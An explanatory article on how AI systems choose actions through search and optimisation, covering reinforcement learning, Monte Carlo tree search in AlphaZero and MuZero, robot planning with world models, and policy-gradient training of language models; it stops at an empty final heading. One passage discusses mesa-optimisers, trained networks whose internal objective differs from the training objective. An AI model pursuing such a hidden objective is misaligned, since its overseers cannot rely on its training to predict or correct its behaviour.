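# How trained AI systems select actions through search and optimisation

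## What does it mean to choose an action by optimising?

Action selection is the step in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system decides what to do next, such as which move to make in chess or which fragment of text to add to a chatbot's answer. One way to decide is by optimising. In the simplest form, a program lists the available actions, scores each one, and takes the one with the highest score. Engineers have built route planners and chess programs this way for decades, and it has become common to picture AI in general as a machine that has a goal and works out how to achieve as much of it as possible.

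Most current AI systems are built on a neural network, a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An automated training process changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs do well by some measure. The trained network may produce good actions without comparing alternatives, it may compare them internally, or a separate program may compare them. Which of these happens matters most in situations that the designers never tried.

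### States, policies and rewards

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour using numerical feedback. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent, which acts, and an environment, which it acts on. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current situation, called the state. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Several actions in a row form an action sequence.

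Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates the parts with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, say 65°F, and the two actions are heater on and heater off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. After many trials it arrives at a rule, called a policy, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy more generally as a function that gives each possible action in each state a probability, so a policy can also be "go left seven times in ten". In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network.

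Rewards are easy to confuse with scores. A reward is a number given for behaviour during training, and the training algorithm uses it to compute changes to the weights. A score is a number that a search assigns to a candidate action or sequence to compare it with others. The finished thermostat's rule keeps switching the heater without any further rewards.

Since one action affects what happens later, training usually aims at total reward, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards. Many systems shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

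total reward = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy calculates that when the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which creates a mild preference for speed. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. When γ is 1, a reward is worth the same whenever it arrives, so in a small grid world where only the goal gives a reward, a step away from the goal can be worth exactly as much as a step towards it.

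A value function estimates the total future reward from a given state or after a given action, and is usually learned. The objective is the quantity that the designers set a search or training process to maximise. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gives a usefully strict definition of search, as a process that generates several partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. A plan in this sense is just a sequence of future actions, so a system can have one without having compared it with another.

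### A courier with three routes

A courier robot has to bring a parcel from a depot to a house. Its program scores every route as 20 minus the number of minutes it takes. Route A crosses a flower bed and takes 8 minutes, so it scores 12. Routes B and C go around the bed, one on each side, and take 10 minutes each, so each scores 10.

The simplest selection rule is to take the highest-scoring sequence. Mathematicians write it as

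choice = argmax over routes of score(route)

where "argmax" means the option that attains the maximum (route A), as opposed to the maximum itself (12). The score contains no term for flowers, so the damage to the bed has no bearing on the comparison. Nor does the size of the lead. Route A would win just as surely with 10.01 points as with 12.

A constraint is a condition that a candidate must meet before its score counts. If the designer forbids routes across the bed, route A is excluded, however fast it is, leaving B and C tied. Other constraints come from the world. In Murphy's mathematical formulation of route planning, the planner chooses actions and states together to maximise discounted reward, subject to the condition that each state follows from the previous one under the laws of motion. Without that condition, the best route would jump straight from the depot to the customer's door.

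Argmax has a softened form, called softmax, in which the probability of an option rises with its score:

P(route) = exp(score(route)/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(score/τ) over all routes

The number τ is the temperature. For the courier it has this effect:

| Temperature τ | Route A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 42.7% | 28.6% | 28.6% |

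As the temperature τ approaches 0, the rule approaches argmax, and as τ grows, the probability of each of the three routes approaches one third. Unlike with argmax, the size of a route's lead matters. At temperature 1, a two-point lead makes one route about 7.4 times as likely as another. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature.

Designers soften the choice partly to encourage exploration, because a learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find out that another is better. A cruder method takes the highest-rated action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Murphy compares this method with softmax for a pair of actions. Softmax at temperature 1 picks the better action 55% of the time when the estimated rewards are 4.9 and 5.1, and almost every time when they are 1 and 9. The cruder method, set to act at random one time in ten,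 picks the better action 95% of the time in both cases. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) combine the two approaches for a chess system in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They apply a softmax to the top-rated moves and mix in a small equal probability for every legal move, to encourage exploration.

When the world is unpredictable, the highest-scoring sequence of actions can also do worse than a policy that responds to what happens. Murphy gives an example with two moves, each up or down. Starting with down scores 20 for certain. Starting with up leads, with equal probability, to one of two places. The second move must be up in one place and down in the other to score 30, and the wrong move scores nothing. Any fixed sequence that starts with up therefore averages 15, so the best fixed sequence starts with down. A policy that observes where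 it has landed before the second move can start with up and score 30 every time. Many planning programs recover part of this loss by carrying out only the first action of their best sequence and then planning again.

### Why a program cannot list every sequence

A system can list three routes, but longer tasks have too many possible sequences of actions to list. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so six turns, counting both players, give 35⁶ sequences, or about 1.8 billion. Eight turns give more than 2 trillion. The board game Go offers around 250 moves a turn, so six turns give about 244 trillion sequences.

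The mathematician Richard Bellman found a way round much of this work in the 1950s. His recursion scores a single step and adds the value of whatever follows it:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in that state, and s′ is the resulting state. If the next state is random, V(s′) becomes an average over the possible next states. The value of a state depends only on the next reward and the values of the states that can follow it.

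Suppose the courier loses one point per minute and gains 20 for the delivery, with no discount, so that a route's total reward equals its score. All three routes share a five-minute road from the depot to a garden gate. From the gate, crossing the flower bed takes 3 minutes and each path around it takes 5. The calculation starts at the far end. The three continuations from the gate are worth 17, 15 and 15, so the gate has a value of 17. The courier loses 5 points getting there from the depot, so the depot has a value of 12, the same answer as the full list gave. If another road also led to the gate, the value of 17 could be reused for that road without recalculating the routes through the garden.

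This reuse saves computation. In a town with 100 junctions and four directions at each, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 moves, but working backwards takes 100 × 4 × 20 = 8,000 one-step comparisons. The method works only if the state includes everything relevant to the future. If the robot's battery can run out, the state must include its charge as well as its location, so the calculation needs a separate value for the gate at every level of charge.

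That requirement limits the exact method. After six turns from the opening position of chess, there are 119,060,324 possible games and 9,417,681 distinct positions, so sequences merge much less than in a small town, and the number of positions keeps growing. Murphy notes that solving the problem exactly becomes intractable once a state combines several independent factors, a difficulty known as the curse of dimensionality. Practical systems therefore use a learned value function in place of the exact value. If the function were perfect, a system could compare actions one step ahead and take the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and value of the next state. Learned functions contain errors that affect the choice, so systems commonly use tree search, which examines some continuations several moves deep before relying on the estimate.

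### Four places where optimisation can occur

The statement "the AI maximises X" can refer to four different processes, and it is a different claim about each.

Optimisation can happen during training, where the candidates are settings of the weights and the objective is usually the expected total reward. Policy-gradient training, for instance, makes small changes to the weights that raise the probability of actions that earned more reward. In this sense, saying that a trained system maximises X describes how its weights came about, but not what the network computes when it acts. Lambert's thermostat ends up with a rule that compares the temperature with 70, without comparing what would happen with the heater on or off. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what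 it optimises for. It gives the example of a bottle cap, which runs no search itself, although its designer searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle.

The usual set-up for training language models on human preferences, as Lambert describes it, treats the prompt as the state and the entire answer as a single action with one reward. But the model writes the answer a small piece of text at a time. Training on whole-answer rewards does not imply that the model compares whole answers before writing one.

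A search program around the network can also do the optimising. Schultz and colleagues built one for board games and call the arrangement external search. Their network proposes moves, predicts the resulting positions and estimates the chance of winning, while a tree-search program uses those outputs to explore continuations and select a move. The claim "it maximises X" is close to literally true here, because the program's code explicitly compares scores, but X is a score based on estimates. For chess, the network learned its win probabilities from the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, so the program selects moves using a learned approximation of those evaluations.

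The third place is the network's own computation. Training may produce a network that itself generates options, evaluates them and selects one. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. They call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimiser. Its internal objective need not match the training objective. In their example, an agent is trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward throughout training, so only a maze with blue doors would reveal which of the two the agent pursues.

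On this definition, whether a network optimises is a fact about its internal structure, and good behaviour isn't enough to establish it. Hubinger and colleagues define a "behavioural objective" as the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve, but they point out that every object has one, since even a bottle cap perfectly maximises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Researchers therefore have to examine the network's internal activity. Taufeeque and colleagues did this with a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They found a plan that drives its moves but no sign that it weighs several plans by value, though they express low confidence in this negative result.

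Finally, a language model can compare options in the text it writes. Schultz and colleagues trained a model to write out a search tree, with positions, moves and values, and to end with its chosen move, without any outside program directing the search. They call this internal search, although the tree is visible in the output. That model follows a fixed procedure learned from its training data. In looser written reasoning, a model might list three options and argue for one, using whatever standard it applies in the text. "It maximises X" then means that the model ranks the options by X in its text and that its action follows the text, and either condition can fail.

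Designers can move optimisation from the moment of decision to training. Planning at decision time is slow, so, as Murphy explains, they can use a model of the environment to generate imaginary experience and train a policy on it. The policy then acts in one pass, without comparing futures, and may take the same actions as the slow planner would have.

Suppose the courier has crossed the flower bed every day for a year, and one night the gardener puts up a fence. Until then, "it minimises delivery time" described all four systems below equally well, but they may respond to the fence differently. A search program with an up-to-date map rules out route A and takes B or C. A network that training shaped to drive straight on at the gate may drive into the fence, unless its training included fences. A network that compares routes internally can switch routes if it represents the fence as an obstacle.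 A robot that plans in written text will go round if the text mentions the fence and controls its wheels.

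## How do programs search through sequences of actions?

The courier's program could score all three of its routes, but a chess program has far too many continuations to score in its limited time, so it needs a way to choose which ones to examine.

In 2017, the strongest chess engines, such as Stockfish, relied mainly on speed. They scored positions with a formula that people and automatic tuning had refined over the years, and used alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side will choose its best reply and skips branches that cannot affect the result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a more selective program, AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi. AlphaZero uses a neural network to concentrate on a few promising lines. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per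 second, against 70 million for Stockfish. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Both programs search, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's strength came from searching and how much from the network.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces both a policy over the legal moves and a value for the predicted result, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. A method called Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to build a tree, with the current position at the root and moves as branches. The tree grows through repeated simulations, 800 per move during training. Each simulation has four steps:

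1. Selection: starting from the root, the program follows moves through the tree, always taking the one with the highest selection score, until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain.
2. Expansion: the program adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: the network computes a policy and a value for the new position.
4. Backing up: the program carries the value back to the root and updates the average value and visit count of every move along the way. It reverses the sign at alternate levels, since a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

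The selection score of a move a is

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N ÷ (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value returned by simulations through move a, and P(a) is the probability that the policy gives the move. The search has visited this move n(a) times and all moves from the position N times in total. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which is a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has seldom tried. Visiting a move shrinks its bonus, and visiting other moves makes its bonus grow slowly.

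Take a position with three moves: a capture, a pawn push and a sacrifice. The policy gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Let c be 1.25, let untried moves start with an average of 0, and let ties go to the move that the policy favours. With some invented evaluations, the first six simulations might go like this:

| Simulation | Score of capture | Score of push | Score of sacrifice | Move taken | Value returned |
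|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Capture | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.13 | Capture | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.18 | Push | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.22 | Push | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.25 | Push | +0.3 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.28 | Capture | 0.0 |

The second simulation goes one move deeper than the first, because the position after the capture is already in the tree. By the third simulation, the capture has an average of 0 and a bonus of 1.25 × 0.6 × √2 ÷ 3, or 0.35. The untried push has a bonus of 1.25 × 0.3 × √2, or 0.53, so the search tries the push next. On the sixth simulation, the search returns to the capture because its bonus has grown, even though its average of 0 is well below the push's 0.3. If the two averages did not change, the search would first try the sacrifice on the 15th simulation.

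When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, even if another move has a higher average. Suppose the push has 700 visits and an average of 0.3, and the search then tries another move for the first time and gets +0.5. Choosing by average would select the new move on the basis of a single network estimate, which may be wrong. If the estimate is accurate, the new move will attract more simulations and, given enough of them, overtake the push in visits. If the estimate is too high, the new move's average will fall as the search looks deeper.

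Averaging may also protect the search from errors in the value function. Silver and colleagues point out that alpha-beta search carries the largest errors up to the root, because it always takes the most extreme value, while errors tend to cancel out in an average over many positions. They suggest this as a possible reason why a search that averages works well with a neural network, whose estimates can be badly wrong in places, but they did not test it separately.

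### How the search trains the network

Suppose the search of the three moves runs to 800 simulations and the averages settle at 0 for the capture, 0.3 for the push and −0.2 for the sacrifice. The push then receives about 91% of the visits, the capture 8% and the sacrifice 1%. AlphaZero records these shares and later trains the policy to reproduce them. When the game ends, it also trains the value function to predict the result, z. The training process adjusts the weights to reduce

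loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a) + a small penalty on large weights

where v is the predicted result and π(a) is a move's share of the visits. The middle term is smallest when the policy's probabilities equal the visit shares. Training therefore pushes the policy from 30% towards 91% on the pawn push, and does the same for every other position in the game. The next search starts from a better policy, wastes fewer simulations on poor moves and produces a better target in turn.

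AlphaZero began with random weights and played 44 million games of chess against itself on 5,000 specialised processors. It overtook Stockfish after four hours. During training, AlphaZero picked moves with probability proportional to how often the search had visited them, instead of always playing the most-visited one. It also added random noise to the policy at the root, so that the search sometimes tried moves to which the policy gave a very low probability.

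AlphaZero's designers wrote the selection formula by hand, but it has a more exact interpretation. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that the visit shares approximate the solution to this problem:

choose probabilities y to maximise Σ y(a)Q(a) − λ × KL(P, y)

The first term is the average value of a move drawn with probabilities y. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far y departs from the policy P and is zero when the two are identical. The search therefore behaves roughly as if it maximised estimated value minus a penalty for departing from the policy.

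The weight of the penalty, λ, equals c√N divided by the sum of N and the number of moves. It shrinks as the search gets longer, so the search stays close to the policy at first and later mostly follows the estimated values. In the three-move example, λ falls from 0.17 after 50 simulations to 0.04 after 800, and the exact solution's share for the push rises from 70% to 91%. If that solution stayed fixed, Grill and colleagues' bound implies that every visit share would be within 0.25 percentage points of it after 800 simulations.

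When a search with few simulations discovers a strong move late, visit counts respond slowly because the move needs many more visits before its share reflects the discovery. Grill and colleagues modified AlphaZero to compute the exact solution from the current averages, which reflects the discovery at once. Their version outperformed the original on Atari video games and continuous control tasks, and its performance stayed consistent with few simulations, where the original did badly.

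### Searching with a learned model of the world

AlphaZero is given the rules of its games, so it can compute exactly which position follows each move. Few real tasks come with an exact simulator like this. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that replaces the rules with a neural network.

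MuZero uses one function to turn an observation, such as a screen image, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a hypothetical action, a second function predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. A third computes a policy and a value from any hidden state. The tree search then works much as in AlphaZero, except that it moves between hidden states instead of board positions and adds the rewards predicted along the way to the value at the end. MuZero uses the real rules only to find the legal moves in the current position. Deeper in the tree, the search can follow illegal moves or continue after the game is over. It therefore depends on the network having learned to give illegal moves low probability and to keep its value constant after the game ends.

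The hidden state only has to produce accurate predictions of reward, value and policy several steps ahead, so it need not depict the board or the screen. This saves the network from modelling irrelevant detail, but it also limits what the search can take into account. If a courier robot learned a model in this way and damage to flowers never affected its reward, training would not require the model to represent the flowers, and a longer search could not account for them if the model left them out.

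MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, without access to the rules. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. The previous best system, R2D2, which learned by model-free training and did no planning, had a median of 1,921%. MuZero did better than R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games.

### Planning when actions are continuous

A robot arm can move its hand any distance in any direction, turn it by any angle and open its gripper by any amount, so its possible actions can't be listed. Two randomly chosen actions will almost never be the same, which makes counting visits to each one useless. Programs for such tasks often use the cross-entropy method, which draws candidate actions at random, keeps the best, and draws the next batch from the region around them.

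Suppose a robot arm has to move 10 cm to the right. The program starts with a bell curve centred on 0 and draws five movements: −12, −3, 4, 9 and 15 cm. The best two are 9 and 15, which miss by 1 and 5 cm. Their average is 12 and their spread is 3, so the program draws the second batch from a narrower bell curve centred on 12. It gets 8, 10, 11, 13 and 16, keeps 10 and 11, and moves the centre to 10.5. After a few more rounds, the curve has narrowed to almost a single movement. *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, a 2026 study of robot planning, favours this method over following the slope of the score, on the grounds that slopes computed through a learned model are noisy and liable to lead to a poor local solution.

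The system in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the method to a real robot arm. Its world model, a network that predicts how an action will change a scene, learned from less than 62 hours of robot video without rewards or labels for success or failure. A person sets a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The system converts the photograph and the current camera image into numerical representations. It then draws 800 candidate actions, predicts the representation each would lead to, and scores each action by how close its prediction is to the photograph's representation. After ten rounds, the arm carries out the chosen action and the process starts again from a new camera image. The calculation takes 16 seconds per action, compared with four minutes for a version that used a video-generating model and a tenth as many candidates.

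The researchers also limited each action to about 13 cm, because the world model's training data contained few larger movements. Across two laboratories, the arm reached a target position in every trial, grasped a cup in 65% of trials and moved a cup to a new place in 80%. However, the system searched only one action ahead in these trials. For the last task, people did part of the planning by giving the system two intermediate photographs, one of the hand holding the cup and one of the cup near its destination.

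Without such help, a short search gets stuck. To put a cup on the other side of a table, the hand must first move to the cup, which may make the scene less like the final photograph. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested the same design of world model with only the final photograph, and the arm failed all 50 attempts with a cup. The researchers then added a second world model that predicts further ahead. An upper search uses it to choose between compressed descriptions, each covering several movements, and the first predicted state becomes the goal for a lower search over individual movements. Success rose from 0% to 70% with a cup and to 60% with a box. In a simulated pushing task, the two-level search raised success from 17% to 61% over the longest distance.

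The same tests included π₀.₅-DROID, a network that outputs arm movements directly without comparing predicted results. It succeeded in 68% of the cup trials and 36% of the box trials, so a robot can complete a task with several stages without explicit search. We can't tell from these results which approach is better, because π₀.₅-DROID received its goals in words and had learned from far more data.

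Better predictions help even when the search method stays the same. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models with between 22 million and 8 billion adjustable weights and used the cross-entropy method to plan with each one. Success in simulated tasks rose steadily with the computation spent on training. Only models with at least 2 billion weights reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

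Searches also work better when they start with better candidate actions. *LeWAM* (2026) describes a system that takes its candidates from a learned policy and scores them with a world model. It succeeded in 89.7% of tasks involving contact with objects, compared with 28.6% for earlier systems of its type, and produced plans 32 times faster than the cross-entropy method. In *Skill-JEPA* (2026), the search chooses between learned skills instead of raw movements. With skills, a program could draw all its candidates at once and take the best, without refitting. This method was the best planner or close to the best on three of the tasks, where it succeeded 77%, 76% and 94% of the time, and it used the same number of predictions per decision as the methods that refit.

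### Sampling and search with language models

A language model's policy gives higher probability to plausible text, so sampling from it already produces good candidates. The simplest search, best-of-n sampling, draws n complete answers to the same question, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer may be another neural network trained to predict human preferences or correctness, or an automatic check, such as running a program against a set of tests.

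If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and its samples are independent, the chance that at least one of n samples is correct is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten samples and over 99.99% for a hundred. A perfect checker finds a correct answer whenever there is one, so the success rate equals that chance. A scorer that cannot distinguish right from wrong picks at random, so the success rate stays at 10% however many samples the model draws. A learned scorer usually falls somewhere in between, but it can do worse than random if its errors tend to favour wrong answers.

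The gain is also smaller when the 10% is an average over questions of varying difficulty. If the model answers half the questions correctly 20% of the time and the other half never, ten samples with a perfect checker give a success rate of 45%, and more samples can never raise it above 50%. Best-of-n can only return answers that the policy already produces. On average, the best of ten samples scores higher than about 91% of the model's answers, the best of a hundred higher than 99%, and the best of a thousand higher than 99.9%. Each step takes ten times as much computation as the one before.

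Tree search is meant to save some of that computation by scoring unfinished answers. The program has the model generate several possible next steps in a solution, scores each partial solution and continues from the most promising. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A complete answer is then correct about 11% of the time. If the model writes three complete answers and a perfect checker examines the final results, the program finds a correct one 29% of the time. If the checker instead examines every step and the model has up to three tries at each, the success rate is 92%, and the model writes no more text than it would for three complete answers.

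This advantage depends heavily on the quality of the step-by-step scores. If the checker lets through half of the wrong steps, the success rate drops from 92% to about 30%, roughly what the three complete answers achieved. Partial solutions are also hard to score, because a strange first step may lead to a correct proof and a sensible one to a dead end. Written reasoning lacks chess's short list of legal moves and clear result at the end of every game. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that tree search had not been successful in its work on reasoning models.

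Search is easier to apply where a program can check the candidates. In a generate-and-test loop, a language model proposes a batch of candidates, an automatic checker scores them, and the best ones go into the next prompt or into further training. AlphaProof searches for mathematical proofs this way, and AlphaEvolve searches for computer programs. Like refitting in the cross-entropy method, the feedback moves the next batch towards what scored well in the last one. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement expresses what its author meant. Tests for a program cover only the cases someone thought to include.

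### How much search adds to the same network

The clearest way to measure what search contributes is to keep the network fixed and change only the search. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) did this with two world models for robot planning, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, each on 96 trials. The baseline was the standard cross-entropy method. An improved version was allowed the same 9,000 candidate sequences but returned the best one it had evaluated instead of the final average. A third procedure, Expand, built on the improved version.

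| World model | Standard search | Improved search | Improved search with Expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 62 of 96 | 71 of 96 | 82 of 96 |
| JEPA-WM | 68 of 96 | 78 of 96 | 87 of 96 |

A diagnostic test attributed most of the improved search's failures (19 of 25 with DINO-WM and 14 of 18 with JEPA-WM) to the search itself rather than the scores. A program written to maximise a score may therefore fall well short of the maximum, so a forecast of its behaviour has to allow for what its search is likely to miss.

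A neural network can play chess well without search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that follows AlphaZero's design, by always playing the move the policy rated most probable. The network earned an Elo rating of 2268, on a scale where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. Some of that strength may come from look-ahead inside the network. But the policy still makes mistakes that a search can correct. Sandmann and colleagues collected puzzles in which the policy chose the wrong move although an earlier layer of the network had favoured the right one. In 97% of them, the network's value function rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the chosen move. A full search would give almost all its visits to the right move.

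The benefit of a longer search depends on the task. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, then tested it with up to 10 seconds. Its play kept improving with the extra time and matched AlphaZero's, which had the exact rules. In Atari games the gains were much smaller and stopped at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there. MuZero played Atari well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy without search.

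Search during training made a larger difference. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero with a network of the same size trained for the same length of time with a model-free method. The model-free network learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. MuZero learned an effective policy even when its searches had only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions. They suggest that by the end of training the policy alone provided much of the benefit of searching.

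## What does reinforcement learning leave in a trained network?

AlphaZero's policy learns by imitating the results of a search, but a language model trained by reinforcement learning usually has no search to imitate. The model writes an answer, a grader gives the answer a reward, and an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, often over thousands or millions of batches.

### How a reward changes the policy

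The standard method for language models is the policy gradient. In the form that Lambert uses most, the update for a single action is

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than the average in that state. The update makes the action more probable if A is positive, makes it less probable if A is negative, and changes nothing if A is zero.

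The formula is derived from the expected reward, which is the sum, over every possible sequence of actions, of the sequence's probability times its reward. Changing the weights changes only the probabilities. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so the slope of the expected reward is the average of the reward times the slope of the log probability, taken over sequences that the policy produces. The algorithm can estimate that average from a sample of those sequences. The world's behaviour also affects how probable a sequence is, but it does not depend on the weights, so it adds nothing to the slope. The method therefore needs no model of the world and no account of why an action earned its reward.

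Take the courier at the garden gate before any training. Its policy is a softmax, at temperature 1, over three adjustable numbers, one for each route. All three start at 0, so each route has a probability of one third. The robot makes two trips. One crosses the flower bed, for a total reward of 12, and the other takes path B, for 10. The average is 11, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With a softmax, the direction that makes a route more probable raises that route's number by 1 minus its probability and lowers each of the others by its own probability. With a step size of 1, which is much larger than engineers would use, the update looks like this:

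| | Route A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Push from the trip across the bed | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Push from the trip along path B | +0.33 | −0.67 | +0.33 |
| Average push | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Probability after | 50.6% | 18.6% | 30.7% |

Paths B and C are equally good, but the robot is now less likely to take B than C because it happened to try B alongside the faster route. Accidents like this can build up until a policy settles on one of several equally good solutions.

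Subtracting the average reduces the role of chance. Without this subtraction, both trips would count as successes, with pushes proportional to 12 and 10. The number for path C would fall by 3.67 simply because the robot had not tried that path. Lambert explains that subtracting a suitable baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected direction.

In this example, each route has its own number, but a neural network computes all its probabilities from shared weights. An update that makes the robot more likely to drive straight on at this gate therefore also affects what it does at other gates. The gate, the flowers or the open ground ahead could trigger the behaviour in future, because the reward does not specify which feature should.

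### Giving credit to early actions

A reward often arrives long after the action that earned it. The basic policy gradient credits each action with the total reward that follows it, so a single reward at the end of a task affects even the first action. If a chess program opens well but loses to a blunder 40 moves later, the update makes the good opening less probable. These errors tend to cancel out over many games, because good openings appear in more wins than losses.

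A value function can give more precise credit. The algorithm credits each step with any reward it earned plus the change in the estimated value:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a language model writes a three-step solution to a maths problem and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct. The value function estimates the chance of success at 0.5 before the first step and 0.8 after it. The second step contains a mistake, which lowers the estimate to 0.3. The third step corrects the mistake and earns the reward. With no discount, the three steps receive credits of +0.3, −0.5 and +0.7, which add up to 0.5, the difference between the reward and the initial estimate. Because the second step's credit is negative, training makes the mistake less probable even though the final answer was correct.

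Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that many developers used for early chatbots, works with a learned value function of this kind. It also limits how much the policy can learn from one batch. Once an action with a positive advantage has become, say, 20% more probable than it was when the model produced the batch, PPO stops pushing it up. The value function for a language model is usually another large language model, which takes a lot of memory and is hard to train well. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) contrasts this token-level credit with the simpler option of applying one reward indiscriminately to the whole sequence. (A token is one of the small pieces of text that a model writes at a time.)

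Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, takes the simpler option. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. In the maths example, the slip would get as much credit as the step that corrected it. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes training with groups of five answers and rewards of +1 or −1. The formula then gives these advantages:

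| Correct answers out of five | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −2.00 |

If all five answers are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training reinforces a correct answer four times as strongly on a question the model usually gets wrong as on one it usually gets right.

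This can teach the model habits that nobody chose to reward. In the same study, training moved a model towards the style it uses when it reasons at length, although the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. According to the paper, a possible cause is that GRPO most strongly reinforces correct answers to questions the model rarely gets right. These questions tend to be harder, and correct answers to them tend to look more like extended reasoning.

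Lambert describes another side effect, caused by averaging the update over each answer's length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long but only −0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Training discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones, so the model can learn to reason for longer than it needs to.

### A deployed policy normally receives no reward

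Q-learning leaves something different in the system. It learns a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state, which estimates the total reward that will follow if the system takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards a target made of the reward just received and the best value available in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

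Suppose the courier has learned that the best action at the gate is worth 17, but its estimate for driving from the depot to the gate is still 0. The reward for the drive is −5, so the target is 17 − 5 = 12. With a step size α of 0.5, the estimate rises to 6 after one trip, 9 after two and 10.5 after three. Repeated updates like these spread values backwards from the delivery to the start of the journey.

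At run time, a system that has learned action values takes the available action with the highest value. It is fair to say that this system picks the action with the most expected reward, as long as "expected" means the learned estimate. A policy-gradient network instead outputs action probabilities. Actions that did well in training get high probabilities, but the network need not estimate any reward to produce them.

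Like the finished thermostat, both systems can act without receiving a reward. Even during training, the reward is normally not part of the network's input. If the courier's owner started deducting points for crushed flowers after training had ended, a robot trained by either method would keep crossing the flower bed. *Two notions of a goal* likewise distinguishes an agent that stops learning at a training cut-off and then only selects actions from one that keeps learning from the results as it acts, as people do.

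Reward therefore explains how training shaped a policy. A network might still represent reward, or the process that assigns it, and use that representation to choose actions. Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce such a network.

### The case against reward as the goal

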